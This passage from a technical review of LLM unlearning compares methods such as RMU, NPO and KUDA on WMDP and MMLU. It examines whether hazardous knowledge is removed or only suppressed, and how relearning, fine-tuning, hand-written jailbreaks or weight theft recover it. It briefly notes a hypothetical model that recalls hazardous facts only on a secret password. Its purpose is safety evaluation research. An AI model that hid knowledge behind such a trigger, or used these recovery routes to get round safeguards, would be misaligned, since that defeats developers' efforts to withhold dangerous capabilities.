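Every method has at least one setting that trades off forgetting against capability, such as the coefficient c in RMU. A single pair of forgetting and capability scores describes the method at only one choice of that setting, so Dang and colleagues' results at layer 7 don't show whether Adaptive RMU is better than RMU or just equivalent to RMU at a stronger setting.

Comparing unlearning methods fairly requires running each one at many settings and plotting WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The models that no other model from the same method dominates form that method's trade-off curve. If one method's entire curve lies on the better side of another's, that method is better regardless of how much capability the developer is willing to lose. If the curves cross, the better method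 depends on how much loss the developer will accept.

Li and colleagues made a plot of this kind for Zephyr-7B in the first release of their paper. They searched 36 combinations of settings for LLMU, 36 for SSD and at least 18 for SCRUB. Their own method, which in that release was CUT, the predecessor of RMU, gave the best trade-offs between low WMDP accuracy and high MMLU accuracy.

Trade-off curves favour methods with a good range of settings and methods whose settings were searched more thoroughly. Each point has some sampling error, and the curve is drawn through the best-scoring points, which tend to be the lucky ones, so a method with 100 runs will tend to look better than an equally good one with 10. If the researchers pick the settings using the same questions they report, the advantage won't fully carry over to new questions. A curve can also include stretches that no developer would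 use. For example, if two methods have both reduced MMLU accuracy to 35%, it matters little which one causes more forgetting.

### Capability budgets

Researchers can reduce the curve of forgetting against retained capability to a single number by setting a limit in advance on how much capability the model may lose. They stop or reject any run that exceeds the limit and compare the forgetting achieved within it. This suits a developer who has a firm limit in mind, but it gives no credit for losing less capability than the limit allows, and the choice of limit can determine which method ranks first.

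In their tests on hazardous biology, Sondej and colleagues allowed a drop of one percentage point on their reduced version of MMLU. When the target was the ability to write Python code, they allowed the loss on retain text to rise by 0.05. Sondej and Yang allowed the loss on WikiText to rise by up to 0.1% for their own method, CIR, and up to 3% for the methods they compared it with. They report that a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger allowed a 5% rise in retain loss.

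These limits are easier to compare as changes in the model's predictions. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.135 for the true next token (a geometric mean, since the loss averages logarithms). Starting from there, each budget permits the following drop:

| Permitted rise in loss | New loss | Fall in the typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.002 | 0.2% |
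| 1% | 2.02 | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.05 | 4.9% |
| 3% | 2.06 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 2.10 | 9.5% |

The strictest and loosest limits in use therefore differ by a factor of about 50. This difference mattered when Sondej and Yang compared CIR with gradient difference and with Circuit Breakers, a method that trains activations on forget text to be perpendicular to the original ones. At a limit of 0.1%, neither gradient difference nor Circuit Breakers lowered WMDP accuracy by more than one percentage point, so a reader would conclude that they hardly work. Sondej and Yang then raised the limit to 3% for these two methods and retuned both so that they could show some effect. They kept 0.1% for CIR because, in their runs, forgetting beyond that point tended not to survive retraining.

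The different budgets put CIR at a disadvantage, so they don't undermine its lead, but they make the headline ratios hard to interpret. Sondej and Yang report that on biology, CIR lowered post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as the best of the other methods. This ratio is large mainly because its denominator, the other method's reduction, is close to zero, and a change of half a point there could halve or double the ratio. The difference in accuracy is more informative.

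A limit on lost MMLU points can also determine which methods pass. On Zephyr-7B, KUDA lost 0.99 points and RMU lost 1.23, so under a one-point limit KUDA would pass and RMU would fail, despite a difference of only 0.24 points. Under a five-point limit, both would pass on Llama-3.1-8B, where RMU lost 4.98 points, but RMU would still fail on Qwen3-8B, where it lost 12.99. A proper comparison would retune each method to fit the limit, and RMU could probably meet the one-point limit on Zephyr-7B by forgetting slightly less. The share of a model's capability that one point represents also varies. It is 2% of Qwen3-8B's above-chance MMLU score and 3% of Zephyr-7B's, but it would be 10% for a small model that starts at 35%.

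The choice of text matters as much as the size of the budget. Most tokens in an encyclopedia article have nothing to do with viruses, so a model could forget virology altogether and hardly change its average loss on WikiText. RMU in its usual form would find it especially easy to stay within a budget on that loss, because WikiText is also its retain set. Sondej and Yang avoided this overlap by measuring damage on WikiText and using other web text as the retain set.

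### Combined scores

Other researchers fold several measures into one number. Fang and colleagues call theirs the knowledge removal degree, or KRD. On WMDP it is the harmonic mean of the shares lost on biology and cybersecurity, F_bio and F_cyber:

KRD = 2 / (1/F_bio + 1/F_cyber)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs, so a method can't make up for failing on one topic by doing very well on the other. For RMU on Qwen3-8B, the shares of 0.77 and 0.54 give a harmonic mean of 0.63.

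This strictness can go too far. Fang and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the MUSE benchmark, which requires the model to forget a set of BBC news articles. The unlearned model reproduced less of the articles' text than a retrained model did and answered slightly fewer questions about them, which meets the standard on both measures. The third measure was whether an attacker could tell that the articles had been in the training data, and on that the unlearned model did slightly worse than the original model. Its KRD was 0.0002, a score that a model that had forgotten nothing could also receive.

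KRD also measures only forgetting. Gradient ascent has the highest score on Zephyr-7B, 0.92, compared with 0.89 for KUDA and 0.87 for RMU, and the damage to retained capability shows only in the MMLU column. Fang and colleagues say that KRD should be read together with a retention score. The reported KRD values are also worth recomputing. They report 0.68 for NPO and 0.57 for SimNPO on Zephyr-7B, although NPO forgot less on both topics, and their formula gives 0.46 for NPO.

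The harmonic mean can also include retention. When the mean is taken of KRD and the share of above-chance MMLU score that the model kept, gradient ascent drops from first to last among the five methods on Zephyr-7B. It scores 0.38, compared with 0.53 for NPO, 0.63 for SimNPO, 0.91 for RMU and 0.93 for KUDA. A simpler score subtracts the share lost on MMLU from the share lost on WMDP. Both scores are zero for an untouched model and for one that guesses at everything, as they should be.

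Both the difference and the harmonic mean rest on an unstated assumption about how much capability loss is acceptable in exchange for more forgetting. Suppose one method removes 70% of the above-chance WMDP score and lowers MMLU by 5%, while another removes 95% and lowers MMLU by 30%. The difference is 65 points for both, and the harmonic mean of forgetting and retained capability is 0.81 for both. Few developers would consider the two methods equally good. A company selling a general assistant would reject the second, while a laboratory worried about a pandemic might reject the first. A combined score is useful for sorting a long list of methods, but the separate numbers must be reported with it.

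### Accuracy after a relearning test

All of these designs can be applied to the model either right after unlearning or after someone has tried to undo it. Sondej and colleagues took the second approach. In each trial, they unlearned, retrained the model for a fixed amount of relearning, and scored it only at the end. This design favors methods whose changes are hard to reverse. Methods that merely hide the answers tend to lose their advantage, as RMU did on the cybersecurity score when Li and colleagues retrained an RMU model on the forget text.

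An unlearned model's score after relearning should be compared with the original model's score after the same extra training, because that training can add knowledge the original model lacked. Sondej and colleagues ran this control, and the original model scored 43.5% on the WMDP biology questions.

Sondej and Yang dealt with new learning differently. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the remaining 20%. If the model recovers a fact that was not in the retraining text, it probably still had some trace of it. They also smoothed the accuracy curve during retraining and took its highest point, since some runs continued longer than was useful to the attacker. Testing on only a fifth of the facts makes the test small. Their final evaluation used 112 biology questions, so the test would have about 22, each worth more than four percentage points.

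A good score after relearning can be misleading because it only shows resistance to one attack, with one learning rate and one amount of data. A more persistent attacker might succeed. Some methods, including MUDMAN, train against a simulated version of the attack, which gives them an advantage if the test resembles the simulation. A model may also relearn slowly because unlearning damaged it in a way that makes all training harder. That would be a loss of capability, which MMLU and WikiText loss might not detect. Retraining the model on an unrelated harmless subject would be one way to check.

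### Unequal tuning

These measures can't make a comparison fair if one method had better settings than the other. The results on Qwen3-8B are an example. Fang and colleagues tuned KUDA separately for each model and used a learning rate ten times higher on Qwen3-8B than on the other two models. They took settings for the methods they compared it with from earlier papers. They did search for RMU settings on MUSE, but they describe no such search on WMDP.

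They attribute RMU's poor result on Qwen3-8B to the model's architecture, which has more layers and normalises some quantities inside its attention blocks. That may be right, but RMU's coefficient and layer need retuning for each model, and values that didn't suit Qwen3-8B could produce the same weak forgetting and heavy damage. The 27% loss on MMLU comes from one setting of RMU, so it isn't yet evidence that RMU works badly on newer models.

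Sondej and colleagues were more even-handed. They ran an automated search of hundreds of trials for each method, with the same amount of computation per trial. In their WMDP experiment, they reported the average of the last 60 valid trials instead of the single best one, which removes most of the advantage of a lucky run. However, they left out the first stage of the main competitor, TAR, so that both methods would fit the same training loop. The version they tested therefore isn't quite the one its developers proposed.

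## Knowledge that is suppressed and knowledge that is removed

Unlearning suppresses knowledge if the weights still encode it and only the model's answers have changed. It removes knowledge if the weights no longer encode it, so the model would have to relearn the material from scratch. Both outcomes can produce a multiple-choice score near 25%, but suppressed knowledge can return without anyone teaching it again.

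### An exact definition

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had begun in 1949 instead, and the training text had given that year. If unlearning really removes the date, it should produce the same weights in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. With Y for the correct answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method, the condition is

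I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The mutual information I is the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. It is zero only when the two are statistically independent. Knowledge is suppressed when I is above zero but the model's own answers are no better than guesses.

When a question has two equally likely answers, the weights can hold at most one bit about it. If a method can read such answers off the weights correctly 90% of the time, the weights hold at least 0.53 bits per question on average. Recovering the facts after unlearning therefore shows that they were suppressed rather than removed. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of removal, because a better method might have succeeded, so its weight depends on how strong the attempt was.

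The condition makes sense only for facts that a model couldn't infer from general knowledge. A model that doesn't know the founding date could still infer that the organization isn't a million years old, so Deeb and Roger apply the definition to questions such as whether it was founded in 1948 or 1949.

Suppression and removal both make a model's ordinary answers wrong, so those answers can't distinguish between them. A linear probe does little better because it reads activations, and the weights can hold information that is missing from the activations. The probes in the WMDP paper scored only slightly above chance on an RMU model, but Deeb and Roger point out that hand-written jailbreaks have extracted knowledge from RMU models. The speed of relearning is more informative. If a few training steps bring a topic back, the model probably never lost it. But judging the speed requires training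 a comparison model that never learned the topic, and the retraining text may itself teach the answers to the test questions.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger split the facts, as Sondej and Yang later did, so that retraining doesn't teach the model the answers it is tested on. They unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain the model on one group of them, T, and test it on the rest, V. If unlearning gave the model a general habit of not answering, retraining on T should break that habit for V as well. But if the facts in V are gone from the weights, retraining on T can't restore them, because the facts in T carry no information about those in V.

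| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major twentieth-century events | Pre-training |
| MMLU | General knowledge, with different subject areas in T and V | Pre-training |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions, without near-duplicates | Pre-training |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning just before the experiment |

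Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger unlearned from plain sentences that GPT-4o wrote from the questions, but they retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. A method therefore had to make the model forget the fact itself and not just one format of it. They compared gradient difference, RMU and a method they call random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options. For the main results, they set each method's strength so that the model's accuracy on the retain questions fell by at most 5%.

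Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts considerably, and training on incorrect answers lowered it less. On the three datasets of pre-training knowledge, training on T then brought accuracy on V back close to its original level, whatever the method. Deeb and Roger express this as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

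The rate was at least 88% on all three. Both models got the same extra training, so practice with the question format can't explain the recovery.

The 88% recovery rate needs a correction for chance. If the original model scored 70%, the retrained model would score 61.6%, and its margin above chance would be 81% of the original's. Deeb and Roger also picked the learning rate and the stopping point by accuracy on V itself, which favours runs that scored well by luck, and they put the sampling uncertainty at up to 5.5 points. None of these problems is large enough to overturn the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

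They also ran the test on a model whose knowledge they knew was suppressed. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts couldn't change during unlearning. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Training on T quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

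The retain loss may explain why knowledge survives unlearning, since it holds the model close to its original behaviour. Deeb and Roger tested this using RMU on the Years dataset. They lowered the retain weight until retain accuracy fell to 25%, and training on T still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates. The facts often came back even with no retain loss. Conflict between forgetting and retaining therefore can't be the whole reason that these methods leave knowledge behind, although examples within the forget set could still interfere with each other.

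### Why the facts must be independent

If T contains clues to V, recovering a fact in V does not show that the fact was suppressed rather than removed. WMDP has pairs of questions about the same thing, such as two on the purpose of one program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, training on T would teach the answer to the question in V. Deeb and Roger filtered out such pairs aggressively, keeping only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

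Random Birthdays is the cleanest dataset, because one invented person's birth year can't be inferred from another's. As a check, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, which exceeds the 25% expected by chance by about as much as sampling error and picking the best run would produce.

On this dataset, recovery stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, those models scored below 35% on V, little better than the model that had never seen the birthdays. Both methods seem to have removed most of what the models had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, benchmarks like TOFU, in which models learn the facts by fine-tuning just before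 unlearning, overstate how well methods would remove hazardous knowledge learned in pre-training.

The birthday result was also sensitive to small flaws in the data. With an earlier version of the dataset, which contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, the test recovered the facts. It no longer did once the duplicates were replaced. Roger's 2024 post on the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, still has the older finding that no method came close to halving accuracy on any of the datasets.

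One commenter on the post objected that perfect removal might look like suppression. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model could leave a gap that matches the missing knowledge so closely that a little related text would restore the rest. This is plausible for connected knowledge, where some facts imply others. Independent facts could be recovered this way only if they could be inferred from the gap, and by the mutual-information definition they would then still be in the weights.

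A low recovery rate is harder to interpret than a high one. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because exposing the facts in T would not expose those in V. Another comment on the post describes a model that recalls the hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a secret password. The test also does not work for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent pieces.

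### How much of RMU's effect runs through one direction

The LessWrong analysis of RMU on Zephyr-7B, which described the method's effect as mostly shallow, found that much of the effect runs through a single direction in activation space for each topic. On hazardous prompts, the unlearned model adds a large component along this direction, which swamps the rest of the activation. Removing this component made the model write coherent text again and restored about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and about 45% of the accuracy it had lost on cybersecurity.

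The analysis treats the unrecovered part as deeper unlearning, but that knowledge wasn't necessarily removed. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy in the same public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, so some of what the single direction doesn't explain is probably suppressed in another way.

Experiments on newer models support the finding that unlearning suppresses knowledge, but they don't test whether the suppression depends on a single direction. Deeb and Roger's main results come from Llama 3 8B. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied RMU to Gemma-2-2B and found that it resisted relearning less well than RMU followed by an extra training stage designed to make unlearning last. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that two of its own methods, which steer activations much as RMU does, "may not be true erasure" and don't withstand attempts to recover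 the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* attributes vulnerability to relearning to a set of dominant directions in the activations, so the single direction in Zephyr-7B may be a simple case of a broader pattern.

### Why the objective permits suppression

Like RMU's forget loss, a loss computed from answer probabilities can be low while the weights still encode the topic. Many settings of the weights give the same probabilities, and updates that start from the trained weights can reach a setting that changes only how the model uses its knowledge.

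Lee and colleagues tested this with an ideal output target. They trained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, however, the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle.

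A randomly initialised model trained on the same oracle outputs relearned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The two matched models had the same target and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from their starting weights. A second experiment, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result. An output-based loss can therefore reach its ideal value without removing any knowledge.

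Targeting activations instead doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is removed. PINT makes the activations independent of the next token, and *Forget What Comes Next* proves that, with full independence, the model can reproduce the text no better than by guessing. That is a strong guarantee about the model as it stands, but it applies only to the activations. The weights could still hold the text in a form that further training would expose.

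The same paper uses a test that doesn't rely on the model's answers. Researchers plant random noise in some training examples, unlearn those examples, and check whether the model's gradients still correlate with the noise. Pawelczyk and colleagues had earlier found that existing methods can leave the noise detectable. Of the methods compared, only PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping the model's abilities near their original level. This result supports PINT, though planted noise is a much narrower target than a topic.

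#### Inactive circuits

Gradient updates also miss any part of the model that does nothing on the forget text. The output of an MLP block is, in simplified form, a sum over its neurons:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here aₖ is how strongly neuron k responds to the current token, and vₖ is the vector of weights through which it contributes to the output. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, the gradient with respect to vₖ is aₖ·δ. If a neuron doesn't respond to any token of the forget text, aₖ is always 0, so the gradient is zero and doesn't change vₖ, whatever it encodes. AdamW can enlarge small gradients, so the weights of neurons that respond weakly may still change. When the gradient is always zero, AdamW changes the weights only if the developer has turned on weight decay, which shrinks them slightly.

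A circuit may be inactive because the forget set contains no text that activates it. For instance, the forget set might cover a fact in English prose while the model also has weights that it uses only for the same fact in another language. Unlearning can also make a circuit inactive. Once the lower layers stop passing on the topic's features, the higher neurons that turned those features into answers no longer activate, and their gradient disappears while their weights are still intact. RMU doesn't update the layers above the chosen one in any case.

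The LessWrong analysis reports that RMU's code changes only the vₖ vectors in the MLP blocks it trains. The researchers suspected that RMU turns the vₖ of neurons that respond to hazardous text towards the random target, so these neurons lose their old contributions. This would explain the part of the effect that persisted. Their checks were inconclusive, but the idea fits the formula, in which only the vₖ of responding neurons change.

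#### Where the probability goes

Another weakness of losses that act on answer probabilities is that lowering one answer's probability raises others, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Most of the gain goes to answers that were already likely. If training could adjust the logits directly, one step of gradient ascent at learning rate η would lower the unwanted token's logit by η(1 − p), where p is that token's probability, and raise the logit of every other token by η times its own probability.

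For example, let the unwanted word have a probability of 0.60, a synonym 0.30 and an unrelated word 0.10. With η at 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Step | Unwanted word | Synonym | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The loss on the unwanted word looks excellent after three steps, but the model gives the same answer using a different word 83% of the time.

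Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They wanted to explain why direct preference optimisation, the method from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO, makes even the preferred answers less likely if it runs for too long. They were not studying unlearning, but *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which builds on their paper, ties the effect to gradient ascent in general and lists machine unlearning among its uses.

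Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tested for the effect in unlearning on the 10% version of TOFU. They sampled answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A second language model judged the most probable answers to be the closest in meaning to the ones the model was supposed to forget. During unlearning, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these rewordings more likely. Gradient ascent later broke the model, which made the rewordings unlikely too, but under NPO they stayed likely.

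One of their examples asks which language an invented author writes in. NPO cut the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied that she mainly writes in English. Li, Wang and colleagues then added the model's own most likely answers to the forget set, which made the rewordings less likely along with the original.

The strength of the effect depends on the model's token probabilities before unlearning. *ReLearn* (2025) found that Llama 2 had several likely next tokens, and suppressing the top one promoted the runner-up. Gemma put its probability on a single token, and suppressing that token spread the probability over random ones.

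Squeezing explains why a model may keep leaking an answer in different wording, which means the knowledge hasn't even been fully suppressed. It doesn't explain why scores return after retraining. It also doesn't directly apply to RMU, whose forget loss doesn't involve answer probabilities.

### A model that never learned the topic

The gold standard for removal, a model that never saw the topic, also supplies the baseline that tests of relearning speed lack.

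In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored some of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

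They also found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they had the models rate each answer by itself instead of choosing from a list, and the filtered models scored at chance.

The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models, and models protected by the activation-based method Circuit Breakers, on WikiText, which is unrelated to the topic. The protection from Circuit Breakers soon wore off, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't rise. Since the filtered models learned nothing about the topic from WikiText, the knowledge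 that returned under Circuit Breakers must have remained in the weights.

These models are small by current standards, and even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions. Roger warns that a large model might guess the filtered facts from the data that remains, and that experiments on smaller models can't fully settle whether it would. A developer who finds out after training that the filter was too weak has to retrain the model from scratch.

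Lee and colleagues achieve a similar result with less compute. They first unlearn with an ordinary method, then distil the unlearned model by training a randomly initialised model to reproduce its outputs on unlabelled text. The new model can learn only from those outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that remains in the unlearned model but doesn't show in them. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the distilled models relearned the removed knowledge far more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

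The outcome of distillation depends on the unlearned model used as the teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the skills to forget, while a teacher unlearned by making its outputs as uncertain as possible had 80% and 1.3%. Distillation from the RMU teacher gave weaker protection. By the same logic, a teacher that reveals the answers in different wording would probably pass them on.

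Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the repair from

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. A higher α gave more resistance to relearning and took more compute to repair. To measure the resistance, they used a scale on which 0 means no better than unlearning alone and 1 means as good as filtering the training data. At its strongest, UNDO matched filtering with 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

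The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data, and they think more would have helped. So far, the evidence that distillation comes close to real removal comes from small models and artificial targets.

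### Suppression behind a controlled service

A developer who never releases a model's weights may not need to remove knowledge from it. Users of a hosted model normally can't alter its activations, and the provider can screen both prompts and answers. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. RMU does make it harder to reach. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that specially optimised prompts elicited hazardous text less easily from the RMU model than from either the original model or models unlearned with NPO.

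Suppression, unlike removal, can also block a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it and did well, but models with Circuit Breakers did not. This matters for a hosted model that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the passage anyway. Combining filtering with Circuit Breakers gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

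Nobody can say how strong suppression is in a hosted model, because a provider can test only the attacks it knows about. People writing prompts by hand got past the unlearning in RMU models that had resisted many automated attacks. The WikiText result implies that customers who are allowed to fine-tune the model might bring the knowledge back by accident through ordinary, harmless training. Theft of the weights would expose everything that unlearning had hidden. A commenter on Roger's post adds that insiders may misuse a model, and that a provider can rarely tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker.

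Removal would also make access easier to control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model retrieve from it only for trusted users. With suppression, that knowledge stays in the weights used for everyone.

Suppression is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a hosted model if the provider keeps the weights secure, controls fine-tuning and doesn't rely on suppression alone. It offers little protection once the weights are public. Deeb and Roger ask that papers state whether a method aims to suppress knowledge or remove it, so that developers don't mistake one for the other.

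## How the parts of one update cancel

A training step on the two-term objective moves the weights in a single direction, set by the sum of the forget gradient and the retain gradient. If the two gradients oppose each other, they partly cancel. Deeb and Roger's runs without a retain loss showed that this conflict can't explain all the knowledge that survives unlearning. But it can reduce how much the model forgets at each step, and a short calculation gives the size of this effect for a small step.

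### The effect of one step

Write g_f for the forget gradient and g_r for the retain gradient. A plain gradient step changes the weights by

change in θ = −η(g_f + λ·g_r)

For a small enough step, the change in a loss is the dot product of its gradient with the change in the weights. (To take a dot product, multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results.) The forget loss therefore falls by about

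η(|g_f|² + λ·g_f·g_r)

where |g_f| is the length of the forget gradient. The first term is the fall that the forget gradient would produce alone. The second is the effect of the retain gradient, and its sign depends on the angle φ between the two gradients, because g_f·g_r = |g_f|·|g_r|·cos φ. Above 90 degrees the dot product is negative, and the retain gradient undoes some of the forgetting. Below 90 degrees it adds to the forgetting. By the same reasoning, the retain loss falls by η(λ|g_r|² + g_f·g_r), so a conflict slows progress on both losses.

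*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this dot product to measure how hard an unlearning task is. It defines the forget gradient with the opposite sign, as the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss, so a large positive value marks a hard case. The hardest case is a forget set identical to the retain set, because any step that raises the prediction loss on one also raises it on the other.

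Suppose both gradients have length 1 and λ is 1. The fall in the forget loss is then η(1 + cos φ):

| Angle between gradients | Fall in forget loss | Length of update | Fall per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00η | 1.41η | 0.71 |
| 105° | 0.74η | 1.22η | 0.61 |
| 120° | 0.50η | 1.00η | 0.50 |
| 150° | 0.13η | 0.52η | 0.26 |

At 120 degrees, a step produces half as much forgetting as at 90. Doubling λ to 2 at the same angle reduces the forgetting to zero, since 1 + 2·(−0.5) = 0. The forget loss then doesn't change, while the retain loss falls by 1.5η.

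Forgetting stops when cos φ = −|g_f| / (λ|g_r|). If the weighted retain gradient is ten times as long as the forget gradient, an angle of only 96 degrees is enough to stop it. The angle is therefore of little use for estimating lost forgetting unless one also knows the gradients' lengths.

RMU shows how quickly the lengths can change. On Zephyr-7B, the forget gradient at layer 7 starts at about 13 and the retain gradient at zero. The weighted retain gradient there is 2,400 times the drift in the retain activations, so it matches the forget gradient once the drift reaches 0.005, and at a drift of 0.05 it is about nine times as long. (These lengths are for the activations. The lengths for the weights also depend on how strongly each weight affects the activations.)

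For any fixed angle above 90 degrees, a higher λ means less forgetting per step. In Zhang and colleagues' NPO experiment, which the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls particularly informative, forgetting scores rose at first and then fell at high retain weights. The effect of λ could explain the fall, but not the initial rise.

### Step length and direction

Going from 90 to 120 degrees halves the forgetting for two reasons. The sum of the gradients is shorter, so the weights move less, and it points further away from the forget gradient. In the table, the update's length drops from 1.41η to 1.00η, and the fall per unit of length drops from 0.71 to 0.50. Each is a 29% reduction, and because the two effects multiply, the total reduction is 50%.

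A developer can make up for the shorter update by raising the learning rate. At 120 degrees, a learning rate 41% higher restores the original update length and increases the fall in the forget loss to 0.71η. The fall is still less than 1.00η because of the update's direction. An experiment that compares forgetting per step at a fixed learning rate will therefore overstate how much conflict reduces forgetting.

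When λ is 2 and the angle is 120 degrees, the update is 1.73η long, which is longer than when λ is 1. But it is perpendicular to the forget gradient, so to first order, changing the learning rate can't lower the forget loss.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, also divide an unlearning update into a direction and a magnitude that the learning rate controls. When they ran gradient difference on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, low learning rates produced too little forgetting and high ones destroyed retained knowledge, which is why a developer can't simply keep raising the rate. On the 5% version of TOFU, NPO with AdamW didn't reach the loss of a retrained model within ten passes through the data, while other update rules did, so some forgetting that looks incomplete may just be slow.

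The forgetting lost to the update's direction is partly avoidable. A theorem by Chen, Niu and colleagues implies that, when the angle φ between the gradients is above 90 degrees, an update of length R can lower the forget loss by at most R·|g_f|·sin φ without raising the retain loss. At 120 degrees and unit length, this limit is 0.87, compared with 0.50 for the summed gradients. Methods that project one gradient away from the other are meant to find this better direction. But an update that reaches the limit leaves the retain loss unchanged, whereas the summed gradients lower it by 0.50. Summing the gradients therefore trades some forgetting for an improvement in retention that the developer may not need.

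### Splitting an update into components

A single dot product covers billions of weights, so it can hide large effects that offset each other. Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns an input vector into an output vector. The gradient for a matrix is a matrix of the same shape, and singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

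Each piece is a rank-one component. It measures how much of the input lies along one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u, to the output. The component's strength is its singular value σ, which is never negative. All the directions have length 1, the v directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u directions. By convention, the components are ordered from strongest to weakest.

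To first order, the components' effects on the forget loss add. Suppose an update has two components that lower the forget loss by 6 and 3, and a third that raises it by 4, in units of η. The gross fall is 9 and the net fall is 5.

To see where the −4 comes from, divide each component into the part contributed by the forget gradient and the part contributed by the retain gradient (with λ at 1). Each singular value is the sum of the two parts, and each fall is the singular value times one part:

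| Component | Forget part | Retain part | Singular value | Fall in forget loss | Fall in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | −2 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 8 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | | | | 5 | 9 |

Component B undoes forgetting because its forget and retain parts point in opposite directions and the retain part is larger. Any component that undoes forgetting must have this form, since the two parts add up to a positive singular value, and so it must also lower the retain loss. Without B, the update would lower the forget loss by 9 instead of 5, but it would lower the retain loss by only 1 instead of 9.

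The gross figure of 9 also leaves out some of the cancellation. The forget gradient alone would lower the forget loss by 2² + 2² + 3² = 17, but part of that reduction is cancelled within B and C. Dividing the update differently would change the positive and negative contributions, and so the gross figure, but the net fall would still be 5.

### Spectral Saliency

In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (August 2026), Bai, Zheng and colleagues prove component-wise versions of this argument and build a method on them. They started from Muon, an optimiser for ordinary training that gives every component of an update the same strength, so that rare patterns in the data count as much as common ones. They reasoned that unlearning needs the opposite, because the weak components may be the ones where forgetting and retention are entangled.

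For each weight matrix, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective, forget and retain terms together.
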